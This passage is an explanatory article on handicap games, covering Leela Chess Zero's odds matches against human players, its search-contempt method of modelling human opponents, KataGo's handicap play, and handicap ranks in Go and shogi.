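None of those five had an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish. Some players drew with accuracy as high as 94%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. An accuracy of 97% is less demanding than it sounds, because Lichess bases the figure on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. Anyone who starts a rook ahead and keeps the advantage will score high almost automatically. The losses are more informative, because they show that a few errors among many good moves were enough to lose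 a game that began with a rook's advantage.

Players who won in the first round received only a knight in the second. Leela won both of these games, including one against the top-rated player, an international master. It also played five games without two knights, winning one, losing one and drawing three. A computer crash caused one of the draws.

### How much thinking time is worth

Extra time helps the side with the extra piece more than it helps the engine. A player who starts a knight ahead has many winning moves to choose from and mainly needs to avoid oversights. Benjamin therefore chose 60 minutes instead of the planned 90. He told Kaufman he didn't expect to do any worse, since the work was mostly checking that he hadn't missed anything.

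One forum member complained that Benjamin had received a knight plus a hundred times as much thinking time. Kaufman (2025) replied in the same thread that more time would have made Leela play worse, because when it searched deeper it found that every move lost against good replies, and it stopped playing moves that a human might answer badly.

The next table uses the Elo formula to compare Leela's performance in faster and slower games.

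| Handicap and opponents | Faster games | Slower games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, against Liang | 2930 at 3+2 | 2600 at slower limits | 330 |
| Knight, against Benjamin | 2850 at 10+3 | 2430 at 60+30 | 420 |
| Rook, against two different groups | 2909 at 3+2 | 2321 at 90+30 | 588 |

In the last row, Kaufman compares the Jerusalem games with 59 games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters in the world's top 50. He concluded that the gap between blitz and classical play was about 600 points. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500, so he thought playing with a handicap widened the gap. This is the least reliable of the three comparisons because different people played the fast and slow games. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem reduces the gap to about 490, and it shrinks further if they were underrated.

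Anyone strong enough to beat Leela at a long time limit should have some shorter limit at which the match is even. At knight odds, that limit was apparently between 3+2 and 3+1 for Navara in early 2024. A year later, Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would need about 10+5.

Kaufman estimates that in classical chess Leela would score evenly against an opponent rated about 2600 when playing without a knight, and about 2400 without a rook. The rook estimate is close to the Jerusalem results, with some allowance for the young field. The knight estimate is less well supported. Leela performed at only about 2430 against Benjamin, although it has improved since then, and its win against the international master in Jerusalem was a single game.

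Kaufman estimates that a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela without a queen. An international master is therefore roughly an even match for Leela without a rook in classical chess and without a queen in blitz. Kaufman's current scale counts a missing king's bishop's pawn as 1, a rook as about 4 and a queen as about 8, so for this player the faster clock offsets about four pawns of extra handicap.

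Leela's other results without a queen also depend heavily on the clock. At 10+3, Benjamin had scored 94% by January 2025, which gives Leela a performance rating of about 2000. At 1+0, Leela scored 81% in 446 games against players with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Ehlvest, a former world number five who was 63 and rated 2532, lost 3–1 at 3+0. Kaufman told Restrepo (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, that Ehlvest attributed the loss to moving faster than he needed to.

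### A queen for a knight

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games within 16 hours. Leela would start without its queen, and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3+0 or similar time limits. Kaufman then allowed 3+1.

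International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day but finished with a score of 20–14. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 32–25, and nobody else scored much above 30%. Leela's performance rating at 3+1 was about 2614, based on the players' classical ratings. Its rating had been more than 100 points higher at the faster limits, though most players had gained experience at those limits before trying 3+1.

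Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped a lot. Leela often blocked the position so that the human couldn't make progress without giving back material, and players frequently failed to win endings when they were only a piece ahead. Draws were easier to get, because Leela usually allowed a repetition when it was far behind, but they did little to help anyone win the prize.

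A second $300 challenge opened on 21 March, with Leela missing both knights and the time limit back at 3+0. The prize would go to the first titled player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, but Leela had a network trained for it. He predicted that the winner would probably need to be of Xiong's class. Players could keep going until they were ahead, so someone slightly weaker than Leela at this handicap would have a fair chance of winning the prize.

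### How far to trust the results

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little because people make simple oversights at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman, replying in the same thread, agreed that longer games with smaller handicaps would be more interesting, but said that titled players rarely accept them for modest prizes. Cheating is also harder to detect in long games. Kaufman suggested that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as someone rated 2200 at 30+10, and that Leela's blitz ratings should come down by several hundred points for long games.

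Most opponents also chose when to play and when to stop. Some were practising or entertaining an audience, and Nakamura talked throughout his match. This probably makes Leela look stronger than it is. People who secretly used an engine would make it look weaker, as would regular opponents who learn how it plays.

Kaufman also has a stake in the results. He runs the engine on his own computers, selects its networks, adjusts its openings after seeing what works and writes many of the match reports. But the games are public, and other people check them. Before the Liang match, Kaufman wrote that an anonymous grandmaster had lost 5.5–4.5 to Leela at 20+5. Blass looked up the games and found an even score at 15+5 plus one blitz loss, and Kaufman accepted the correction. Players outside the project also describe Leela as hard to beat. The Lichess blogger ArnieChipmunk, a candidate master, needed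 almost 100 attempts to win one game when Leela played without a rook.

The main gap is in slow games against elite players. Kaufman wrote in early 2025 that blitz without a knight had become so easy for Leela that it could no longer reveal further improvement, and that Leela needed rapid games against top opponents.

### Larger handicaps under the same rules

Leela was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess when it lost to Navara. Over the next two years, the rules of chess didn't change, but the handicaps that Leela could overcome in blitz grew:

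| Period | Missing from Leela's side | Kaufman's current value, in pawns | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Knight | 3 | 2500 to 2700 |
| December 2024 | Knight | 3 | 2930 |
| February to November 2025 | Rook | 4 | 2909 |
| March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 5 | 2614 |

In 2025, Leela did about as well without a rook as it had without a knight the previous December. By 2026, it could start without its queen against opponents missing a knight and do about as well as it had without a knight two years earlier, although the 2026 games were slightly faster.

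These gains show that the depth of chess alone does not determine how large a handicap skill can overcome. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman credits them to networks trained on handicap games and to a search that allows for the moves humans are likely to miss. Some single upgrades had large effects. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that a new network in 2025 added about 100 rating points at handicaps such as two knights, based on tests against programs that imitate human play.

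If Leela is rated 3500 at ordinary chess, playing without a knight lowered its performance by about 1,000 points against Navara and only 570 against Liang. The depth of a game still matters, because no amount of training would help an engine beat an attentive adult at tic-tac-toe. Chess gives people many chances to go wrong even when they start a queen ahead, but an engine trained only for even games takes little advantage of them. Kaufman expects the handicap versions to keep improving much faster than engines can at ordinary chess.

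## Search-contempt: winning from behind by modelling the opponent

An engine built for even games chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, which works badly when the engine starts without a queen. Suppose it has two moves. After the first, almost any reply wins for the opponent. After the second, only a strange-looking king move wins, and a human would find it 40% of the time. Both moves lose against perfect replies, so the engine rates the second no higher, although it would escape from the lost position 60% of the time by playing it.

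Real engines rarely search to the end of the game, so they usually give two losing moves slightly different values. The difference reflects how far behind the engine would be if the opponent replied well. An engine may therefore choose a simple position in which it is eight pawns behind over a confusing one in which it is nine behind, where a human would have far more chances to go wrong.

Equilibrium play assumes that the opponent will make the best replies. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to contrast this with exploitative play. Someone who throws each option equally often can't be beaten in the long run, but only breaks even against an opponent who always throws rock. Always throwing paper would beat that opponent until they noticed and switched to scissors.

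Equilibrium play protects a chess player in an even game, since a perfect player presumably can't lose from a level position, but from a lost position it guarantees nothing better than a loss. A player who tries to exploit the opponent's errors and misjudges them also loses, so the side without a queen risks very little by trying. Leela's developers took this approach further in three steps between 2023 and 2025.

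### Telling Leela that the opponent is weaker

The first step was contempt, a setting that treats the opponent as weaker than the engine. Leela's version uses its neural network's separate estimates of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. According to the chess blog ChessEngineLab, a position can be equal because neither side has winning chances or because both do. A position drawn 96% of the time and one won 40% of the time and lost 40% can both have an expected score of 50%. The second is more promising against a weaker opponent, who is more likely than the engine to make a mistake.

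Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains how to use the setting. The user enters a rating for Leela and its lead over the opponent, and the program adjusts the chances of a win, draw and loss to suit players of that strength. For games that Leela starts a knight down, the suggested values are a rating of 2700 and a lead of 250. These numbers change which positions Leela prefers without weakening its search, which still finds tactics that a 2700 player would miss. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, likens the setting to telling Leela that its opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for openings that give the best winning chances.

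Sadler observed that playing the best moves mattered much less in these games than keeping up the tension, even if that meant sacrificing pawns when already a knight down. In one blitz game, a human rated 2354 on Lichess tried to return the extra piece for a pawn to break up Leela's attack. Leela ignored the offer and castled, because keeping the human's pieces hemmed in was worth more than winning one back. It still sometimes traded off an active enemy piece so that its pawns could restrict the rest.

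Keeping pieces on the board may also suit engines if people find complicated positions hard to handle. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, measured tension by mapping which pieces attacked, defended or controlled which squares in 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 games between engines. Tension peaked higher in the grandmaster games than in the engine games, around the end of the memorised opening, but then fell faster as the players exchanged pieces. Among humans, total tension over a game rose with rating and with the time available. These results fit the idea that complicated positions are hard for people, but don't prove that tension causes their errors, since players also simplify because they are already winning.

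Contempt worked less well as the handicap grew, because the network had learned from games in which both sides started with all their pieces. Contempt changed how the program used the network's estimates but couldn't correct the estimates themselves. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate positions as though the bishops were still there, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

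### Training against imitation humans

The next step was to train networks on handicap games. According to Marcogio9, the developers had Leela play with contempt and without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. They then used these games to adjust an existing Leela network. Kaufman puts the number of games at 100,000 to 500,000, depending on the network, and thinks training from scratch would take millions. The early opponents included versions of Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of people with a given rating.

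The two sides never swapped colours. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explained in Kaufman's discussion thread that the network therefore learned handicap play for one colour and human play for the other. When it searched the opponent's possible replies, it gave more weight to those a human was likely to choose, including mistakes.

The new networks were much stronger than contempt alone, and most of Leela's improvement between the Navara and Liang matches came in this period. They also needed to examine fewer positions to find a reasonable move. In a post, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that each further point of missing material lowered performance by only about 70 rating points, compared with Kaufman's old figure of 200 per pawn. The estimate is rough, because it implies a gap of about 210 points between the bot that gives a queen and the bot that gives a queen for a knight,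 while the same post puts that gap at more than 400.

### How the search works, and what Joshi changed

A human-like network still left a problem in the search that Leela runs before each move. This search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves already in the tree, choosing one for each side in turn.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and have the network estimate its value and the probability of each next move.
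3. Pass the value back along the path and update the average result of every move on it.
4. After the planned number of repetitions, play the move that the search has tried most often.

In the first step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far for the side making it, P is the probability the network gave it, and c is a constant. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. When a position has had few visits, the network's probabilities largely determine which moves the search tries. As n grows, the last term shrinks and Q dominates, so the search concentrates on the moves with the best results so far.

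That is sensible for Leela's own moves, but over a long search it gradually turns the simulated opponent into a much better player than the human the network learned to predict.

In *Search-contempt* (2025), Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, changes only how Leela searches the opponent's moves. At each position where the opponent is to move, the ordinary search runs for a set number of visits. The program then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies. On every later visit it draws a reply at random in those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

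Suppose Leela is considering a trap. Leela scores 60% if the opponent makes a natural capture, but only 4% if the opponent finds a quiet refutation. A safer move would give Leela 10%. The table shows how the search might value the trap if the program freezes the proportions after ten visits.

| Search | Visits to the capture | Visits to the refutation | Value of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, 10 visits | 7 | 3 | 43% |
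| Ordinary search, 1,000 visits | 20 | 980 | 5% |
| Search-contempt, 1,000 visits | 700 | 300 | 43% |

After 1,000 visits, the ordinary search has found the refutation and chooses the safer move. Search-contempt has also examined the refutation, but still gives the opponent a 70% chance of missing it. It uses the extra visits to work out how Leela should continue after each reply.

### Why more search made Leela weaker

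Joshi tested both methods against the same fixed opponent in games without a queen. The last column gives the difference between them in rating points, treating the win percentages as expected scores.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% | about 110 |
| 800 | 35% | 58% | about 160 |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% | about 450 |

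Increasing the ordinary search from 100 positions to 800 helped because Leela overlooked less. At 20,000 positions, Leela found so many of the opponent's best replies that it avoided moves a real opponent might have answered badly. Kaufman had described the same effect when discussing the Benjamin match.

The developers had dealt with the problem by limiting the search. Joshi gives the best limits as about 800 positions when Leela plays without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. The limit was lower for larger handicaps, probably because less searching was needed to find that every move lost. The lower limit meant that Leela looked less far ahead in the games where it most needed to outplay its opponent.

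Search-contempt removed this conflict in the test, since its results kept improving with more search. With each method at its best setting, search-contempt gained about 370 rating points. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against humans online. That figure is the better guide to practical strength, because the test used a single fixed opponent, which can't adapt and may happen to make the kind of errors that the method predicts. Joshi also doesn't say how many games the test included or how strong the opponent was.

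Freezing the replies too early creates the opposite danger. In one of Joshi's experiments, search-contempt played both sides of an ordinary game and froze each opponent's replies after five visits. In a level position, it pushed a pawn because the network rated the resulting position as even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. A deeper search valued it at −0.82, close to a certain loss. The move might be a good gamble against an opponent whose judgment is no better than the network's initial evaluation, but it loses against anyone who looks further.

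Later versions are meant to guard against this. Mcgowan described a search that devotes part of its effort to finding the opponent's best replies, to prevent blunders, and the rest to sampling from the frozen ones. It still eventually stops setting traps. He suggested giving the imitation human a separate search, so that it couldn't use everything Leela's own search had discovered. According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela also now examines more positions once it has recovered from an objectively lost position. Ordinary caution is useful again at that point because a mistake could lose the game.

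### Strong and weak versions of KataGo

KataGo, a leading Go program, had used a related idea several years earlier. Its creator, David Wu (posting as lightvector, 2020), explains in *KataGo new run* that some training games set a version with a lot of search against one with little. The version with more search started at a disadvantage, either in handicap stones or in points. The network received an input indicating which side it was playing.

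The stronger side learned to complicate the position, while the weaker side learned to play solidly. Because one network learned both roles, each side had to cope with the other's latest methods. A trick that relied on the weaker side repeating a mistake would stop working once the network learned to avoid that mistake.

In a real handicap game, KataGo searches normally for both players, but the network receives the signal for the stronger side on White's moves and for the weaker side on Black's. The search therefore looks for positions from which a strong player would do well against a weak one. The new version no longer began by invading all four corners at the point on the third line from each edge, although it still often played that move in even games. lightvector guessed that these invasions settled the corners too early and made the game easy for Black.

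KataGo's model of a weaker player is more general than Leela's, but less human. In training, the weaker side searches less and never chooses a bad move on purpose, whereas people also misjudge unfamiliar shapes, tire and run short of time. Even with little search, KataGo plays like a strong amateur, so beginners make many errors that KataGo hasn't specifically learned to provoke.

People can also know things that a limited search wouldn't find. In an interview by the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse discusses a complicated corner sequence from KataGo's 2026 match against the top professional Shin Jinseo. KataGo treated the sequence as difficult for its opponent, but Shin had memorised the answers. However, the organisers had apparently left the handicap mode off for that match.

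### When the model of the opponent is wrong

Leela lost points in Jerusalem by overestimating its weaker opponents and allowing them early draws by repetition. Against an opponent 200 rating points below the break-even level, Leela's expected score at the start of the game is about 76%. A draw then loses it up to a quarter of a point, depending on how badly the opening went.

Underestimating the opponent can also lead to unsound moves, and it is easy to do by accident. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that the first version used a rating scale suited to matches between engines. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, the user had to enter 2750 and 2550. Sadler had entered 2700 and 2300 with the effect set to half strength, which roughly simulated a game between players rated 2300 and 1950. Leela's suggestions were interesting, but some would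 not have been sound at the highest level.

Opponents also learn how Leela plays. It often retreats a piece to avoid an exchange and steers for pawn structures that few people know. Opponents who have seen this many times can prepare for it, as Navara did. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, Xiong said that playing many one-minute games in which Leela started without a queen had helped him win the queen-for-knight challenge.

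Lantz compares the problem to poker. A perfect strategy can't lose money in the long run, but it wins less than it could from a weak player. Good players therefore depart from perfect play to exploit an opponent's habits, which makes them exploitable too. They may fake a weakness, wait for the opponent to attack it and then switch strategies. Lantz likens this to fighter pilots circling a point that neither ever occupies.

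The most extreme case comes from Go. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo by finding flaws in its play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, shows a game in which the program played so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% by move 9. The program later surrounded a group of stones that KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that the program, using 4,096 steps of search per move, won 54% of its games against a version of KataGo that used 64 steps and ranked among the world's top 20 players. The program still lost to a person who had never played Go before joining the project.

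Its victories therefore required almost no general skill at Go, only knowledge of one opponent's mistakes. Morse told Lantz that KataGo's developers have since trained the program on the positions it misjudged, and that the best-known attacks no longer work.

### How many errors, and who can find them

A count of skill levels doesn't measure how often the weaker player will err in positions the stronger one can create. Suppose a player makes 40 moves and errs on one in 20, losing two pawns' worth each time. The total loss is four pawns, about the value of a rook on Kaufman's current scale. If the stronger side can create positions in which the same player errs on one move in ten, the total rises to eight pawns, about the value of a queen.

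The stronger side can now give twice the handicap, although the rules and the weaker player haven't changed. This calculation is optimistic, because it ignores the stronger side's own errors and assumes that the stronger side punishes every mistake and that the weaker player can't exchange enough pieces to win first. But it shows why ratings from even games can underestimate the handicap that skill can overcome. Those ratings measure how often people err in positions that arise between similar players, while an engine prepared for handicap games looks for positions in which they err more often.

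The method still needs an opponent who makes mistakes. A perfect chess player with an extra knight would refute every trap, and setting traps would only make the engine lose sooner. A deeper game helps the side giving the handicap only if the weaker player still makes errors with the handicap and the stronger player knows that opponent well enough to find them.

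## Handicap ranks in Go and shogi

Handicap games are now rare in chess, but they have stayed in use in Go and shogi (Japanese chess), where amateurs hold ranks that determine how large a handicap they should receive. These players' rating records show how much the value of a fixed handicap changes with the level of play.

### One stone per rank

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. Each player tries to enclose more of the board than the other and scores a point for every empty intersection enclosed.

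In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player takes Black and has two or more stones on the board before White's first move. According to the British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps*, these stones go on marked points in an established pattern, and few games use more than nine. The normal rule is one stone for each rank of difference between the players, so a 5 kyu player receives three stones from a 2 kyu player. The Japanese Go association Nihon Ki-in (2021) used this rule at an amateur event, with a limit of nine stones for kyu players.

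A stone is a unit of skill as well as a handicap, much as a rook once was in chess. Two players are three stones apart if a three-stone handicap makes their games even, and someone who keeps winning when given three stones should move up a rank.

### Why two stones are worth about 18 points

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties. In *Table*, the Go blogger antti (2020) explains why a whole move is worth twice as much as komi. Suppose Black passes at the start of an even game with a komi of 6.5. White now moves first, so for the game to be fair, White would have to give Black 6.5 points instead of receiving them. Black therefore lost about 13 points by passing.

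With a two-stone handicap, Black gets only one extra move, because Black would have placed the first stone anyway. Black also no longer gives White komi to compensate for going first. The extra move is worth 13 points and the komi 6.5, for a total of 19.5 points, or one and a half moves. Two free moves would be worth 26. White usually keeps half a point to break ties, which leaves 19. KataGo's estimate in *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* is 18.4 points. Shin Jinseo received this handicap against KataGo in 2026, and Nate Morse described it to Lantz as one and a half passes.

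Each further stone adds 12 to 15 points by KataGo's estimates, for a total of 107 at nine stones. These estimates become less certain as the handicap grows. When antti searched for the komi that made each handicap game even in KataGo's evaluation, the result for nine stones was 122.5 points. A reader replied that a 1969 book gave a figure of about 140, based on games played out between professionals.

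For a gap of one rank, the weaker player takes Black and White receives no komi, an advantage worth only half a move. The traditional handicap is therefore half a stone too small at every gap. The European Go Federation's rating system allows for this by treating H handicap stones as worth H − 0.5 ranks. In an exchange with Pio2001 in *Revised European go ratings*, the Dutch amateur gennan explains that if A can give B three stones and B can give C three stones, A and C are five ranks apart, so the fair handicap between them is 5.5 stones, not six.

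Online results show the effect of the missing half stone. OGS's *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020), from a large Go server, covers about 240,000 full-board games with handicaps of one to three. Black won 44 to 45% of them. Black did much better among players ranked 6 dan and above, but there were only 257 such games. Black won 70% of the 164 blitz games in this group and 41% of the slower ones. In chess, fast games helped the side giving the handicap, so the opposite result in Go blitz may come from a few unusual players.

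*Revised European go ratings* (gennan, 2017) found that Black won close to half the games in European tournaments when the handicap matched the rating gap, including the half-stone correction. This seemed to hold at every level, though large handicaps were rare. The agreement comes partly from how ratings are set. Players declare a rank when they enter a tournament, often based on informal handicap games, and the federation resets their rating if the rank has risen enough. gennan thinks these resets keep the ratings in line with handicaps.

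### What a rank is worth near the top

A rating based only on even games can't determine a handicap. As HermanHiddema pointed out in gennan's thread, knowing that one player beats another 83% of the time doesn't reveal how many stones would make their games even. That is why the federation keeps its amateur ranks 100 points apart at every level and uses a separate formula to convert ratings into winning chances. In the version described in the European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system*, the odds that a player rated r₁ beats one rated r₂ are

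((3300 − r₂) / (3300 − r₁))⁷

A 1 dan player is rated 2100 and a 1 kyu player 2000. The odds are (1300/1200)⁷, or 1.75 to 1, so the 1 dan player wins 64% of the time. The same 100 points mean much less among beginners and much more among professionals:

| Players one stone apart | Stronger player wins | Equivalent Elo lead | Typical swing in the final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu and 19 kyu | 56% | 39 | 93 points |
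| 10 kyu and 9 kyu | 58% | 57 | 64 points |
| 1 kyu and 1 dan | 64% | 97 | 37 points |
| 6 dan and 7 dan | 75% | 187 | 20 points |
| A top professional and someone 100 points lower | 85% | 298 | 13 points |

The Elo leads from 20 kyu to the top professional grade add up to about 2,660 points, enough for a chain of 38 players in which each beats the next 60% of the time.

The European Go Federation attributes the trend to stronger players being more consistent. If one stone cancels a one-rank difference at every level, the stronger player must gain an average of about 13 points a game at every level. To show how consistent players would have to be, the last column of the table gives the standard deviation around that average that would produce the winning percentage, assuming a bell curve. A 13-point edge usually decides a game between top professionals but often disappears between beginners,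 who lose whole groups of stones by oversight. A missing knight matters more to strong chess players for the same reason.

The percentages are less certain than the trend. In *New EGF algorithm implemented*, a member of the federation's rating commission says the original curve was more or less a guess, made with little data. It gave a player rated 2100 a 71% chance of beating one rated 2000, but such players were winning about 60% of the time. The commission fitted the present curve to results, and the federation adopted it in 2021. Another participant worried that inaccurate ratings would make real differences in skill look smaller, since some players listed as 100 points apart are really equal. They simulated normal rating fluctuations and found the effect negligible, although that doesn't rule out larger errors in the ratings of people who rarely play.

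Other sources give different Elo values for a stone. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, collected estimates ranging from about 50 points on one server to a constant 270 in the American system, which he considered far too high for weak players. For professionals, he used a finding that one point of komi shifted Black's winning rate by 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying that effect by 14 points per stone gives 302 Elo points, almost the same as the European formula, though Labelle calls this a bold extrapolation. In raw European results quoted in *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities* (2013), the win rate against someone two ranks weaker also rises steeply with rank, from 60% for a 9 kyu player to 92.5% for a 7 dan player.

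A large handicap offsets a much greater difference in winning chances at high skill levels than at low ones. By the European formula, nine stones will even up a match in which a 20 kyu player would otherwise win one game in ten, and also a match between a 1 dan amateur and one of the best professionals, in which the amateur would otherwise win about one game in 5,600.

KataGo's estimates, which hold the rules constant, support the earlier prediction that a fixed head start counts for less in a longer game. If Black moves first and White gets only half a point, KataGo puts Black about five points ahead on all three standard boards. It gives Black a 98% chance of winning on the 9×9 board, 91% on the 13×13 board and 76% on the full board, equivalent to advantages of about 670, 400 and 200 Elo points. These are a program's forecasts rather than match results, and human errors would pull all three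 percentages towards 50%.

### Professional ranks

Professional Go players have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. The European Go Federation provisionally rates a professional 1 dan the same as an amateur 7 dan and puts only 30 points between professional grades, so all nine grades fit within 240 points, or 2.4 stones. By the formula, a professional 9 dan beats an 8 dan 64% of the time, the same as an amateur 1 dan against a 1 kyu. If each grade were a full stone wide, nearly all professionals would fall into two or three grades.

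The narrow spacing dates from before komi, when professionals gave one another handicaps smaller than a stone. The smallest let the weaker player take Black in two games out of three, according to *Professional Go handicaps*. At today's value for the first move, that is worth about two points a game on average. Professionals also keep their grade for life, so an ageing 9 dan may be weaker than a young 4 dan.

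### The shogi ladder

Shogi players start with 20 pieces each on a nine-by-nine board. The strongest are the rook and bishop, and each player has one of both. The lance, which moves only straight forward, is among the weakest. In a handicap game, the stronger player removes pieces and then moves first. The next table shows the Japan Shogi Association's handicaps for amateurs alongside those that *Shogi rating and ELO* (Fernandez, 2009) lists for the New York Shogi Club.

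| Missing from the stronger side | Rank gap, Japan | Rating gap, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the weaker player moves first | 1 | 21–60 |
| Lance | 2 | 61–180 |
| Bishop | 3 | 181–300 |
| Rook | 4 | 301–420 |
| Rook and lance | 5 | 421–540 |
| Two pieces: rook and bishop | 6–7 | 541–660 |
| Four pieces: also both lances | 8–9 | 661–780 |
| Five pieces: also one knight | – | 781–900 |
| Six pieces: also both knights | 10 or more | 901 or more |

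European and American shogi ratings use the same 400-point formula as chess, as FESA's *Elo System* explains, so each full step in New York corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. Organisers adjusted these handicaps slightly over the years as results came in. The Japanese rank gaps are set more by convention. An earlier system gave a lance for a difference of one rank instead of two, and neither system suits professionals, whose ranks are closer together.

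The steps are probably less even than the table suggests. Kaufman, who has also written a guide to shogi handicaps, considers the six-piece handicap immensely larger than the four-piece one, although the association treats it as the next step. He quotes the late professional Nada Rensho, an authority on large handicaps, as calling it nearly twice as large, and he thinks this is only a slight exaggeration.

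Even so, strong kyu players often lose to professionals who start without six pieces. Kaufman says that many of these kyu players play a normal opening and don't attack the edges of the board, where the missing lances and knights leave the professional weak. The game then resembles one in which the professional is missing only the rook and bishop, and a player needs to be about 2 dan to win that game. Most published openings for the six-piece handicap attack only one edge, so even players who study them don't get its full value.

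Teachers go further and remove everything except the king and pawns. Nakakura (2019), in *Bible of Handicap Game*, says beginners find an even game hard because they have too many pieces to watch, and a handicap helps them see where the weak points are. The strongest players also once used handicaps. In the 1956 match for the Osho title, Kōzō Masuda won the first three games against Yasuharu Ōyama, who held the Meijin title, and then had to play him without a lance.

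### When captured pieces come back

A captured shogi piece joins the captor's side and can return to the board on almost any empty square. Exchanging pieces therefore doesn't magnify an advantage as it does in chess. Suppose one side has ten equal pieces and the other has eight. In chess, six exchanges leave four pieces against two. In shogi, each player gains a piece for every one lost, so the count stays ten to eight.

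Capturing a piece also reduces a handicap more in shogi than in chess, because the captured piece changes sides. If a player with eight pieces against ten captures one without losing any, that player still trails nine to eight in chess but is level at nine each in shogi. The pieces removed at the start don't come back, but one mistake by the weaker player can make up for two of them.

GNU's *Differences between shogi and chess* adds that shogi has far fewer draws than chess and no endings with only a few pieces. A player with a material advantage has to keep attacking the opponent's king and defending their own on a crowded board. Shimmin (2003) thought chess odds changed the game more, because the side with extra material can aim for a winning ending from the first move.

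### How many stones make a knight?

Go has the smallest handicap steps of the three games. A stone is worth about 100 Elo points around 1 dan, and players can adjust komi by a single point. The main shogi steps are worth about 120 Elo points. In chess, the step from a knight to a rook is worth about 330 Elo points for a player rated 2000, by Kaufman's estimates.

Go handicaps also change the game least, since the extra stones are ordinary ones on points where players often start anyway. Shogi handicaps need their own openings, which players have worked out for most of the standard handicaps. In chess, removing a piece disrupts the usual openings and rewards exchanges.

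In Go and chess, the same handicap corresponds to different skill gaps at different levels. Labelle fitted a curve to chess odds matches and estimates. On that curve, a pawn is worth about 70 rating points at a rating of 1000, 190 at 2000 and 410 at 2800. The New York shogi table uses the same rating gaps at every level, but perhaps only to keep the table simple.

Converting stones into knights would first require a way to match Go players with chess players. Kaufman values a knight given to a player rated 1800 at 442 Elo points. In Go, a player 442 points above a 10 kyu would be 6.7 ranks higher and should give about seven stones, but a player 442 points above a 1 dan would be only 3.7 ranks higher and should give about four. So a knight is worth about seven stones if the 1800 player corresponds to a 10 kyu, and about four if the player corresponds to a 1 dan.

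One could match the players by the share of competitors they beat, by hours of study or, if it were known, by their distance from perfect play, but these methods might give different results. The length of the games would also matter, because Kaufman's figure is for rapid games, while the European Go ratings exclude games of under 30 minutes. Shogi players roughly equate a six-piece handicap with a queen in chess or nine stones in Go. But nine stones are worth about 590 Elo points to a 10 kyu and 1,500 to a 1 dan, and Kaufman's estimates for a queen range from 700 to more than 1,700.

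## Shin Jinseo against KataGo with two handicap stones, 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took two handicap stones from KataGo and won the match 2–1. Professionals had been taking handicaps from programs for years and had mostly lost.

In an early series, the program Golaxy played White without komi, giving Black an advantage of about half a move. Hane reports in *Golaxy vs Top Players 30 Handicap Games* that Golaxy won all 30 games against top professionals and one amateur. Xie Ke, a 5 dan professional, then beat it in a complicated fight near the end of the game. One participant in the discussion guessed that the best humans would have a good chance of playing evenly with a handicap of two whole moves, or about 26 points.

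Lee Sedol, who had won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016, played three retirement games against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019. He received two handicap stones in the first game and won it after HanDol missed a capture. He lost the second game, which had no handicap, and the third, in which he again received two stones.

The largest set of results comes from FineArt, a program that gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the Fox Go server. Morse told Lantz that FineArt wins about 90% of these games, slightly fewer against the very best players and slightly more against average professionals. By the Elo formula, a 90% score means FineArt is still about 380 points ahead after giving the handicap. But these are casual games with a minute per move and no serious prize.

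### Seven professionals in Seoul

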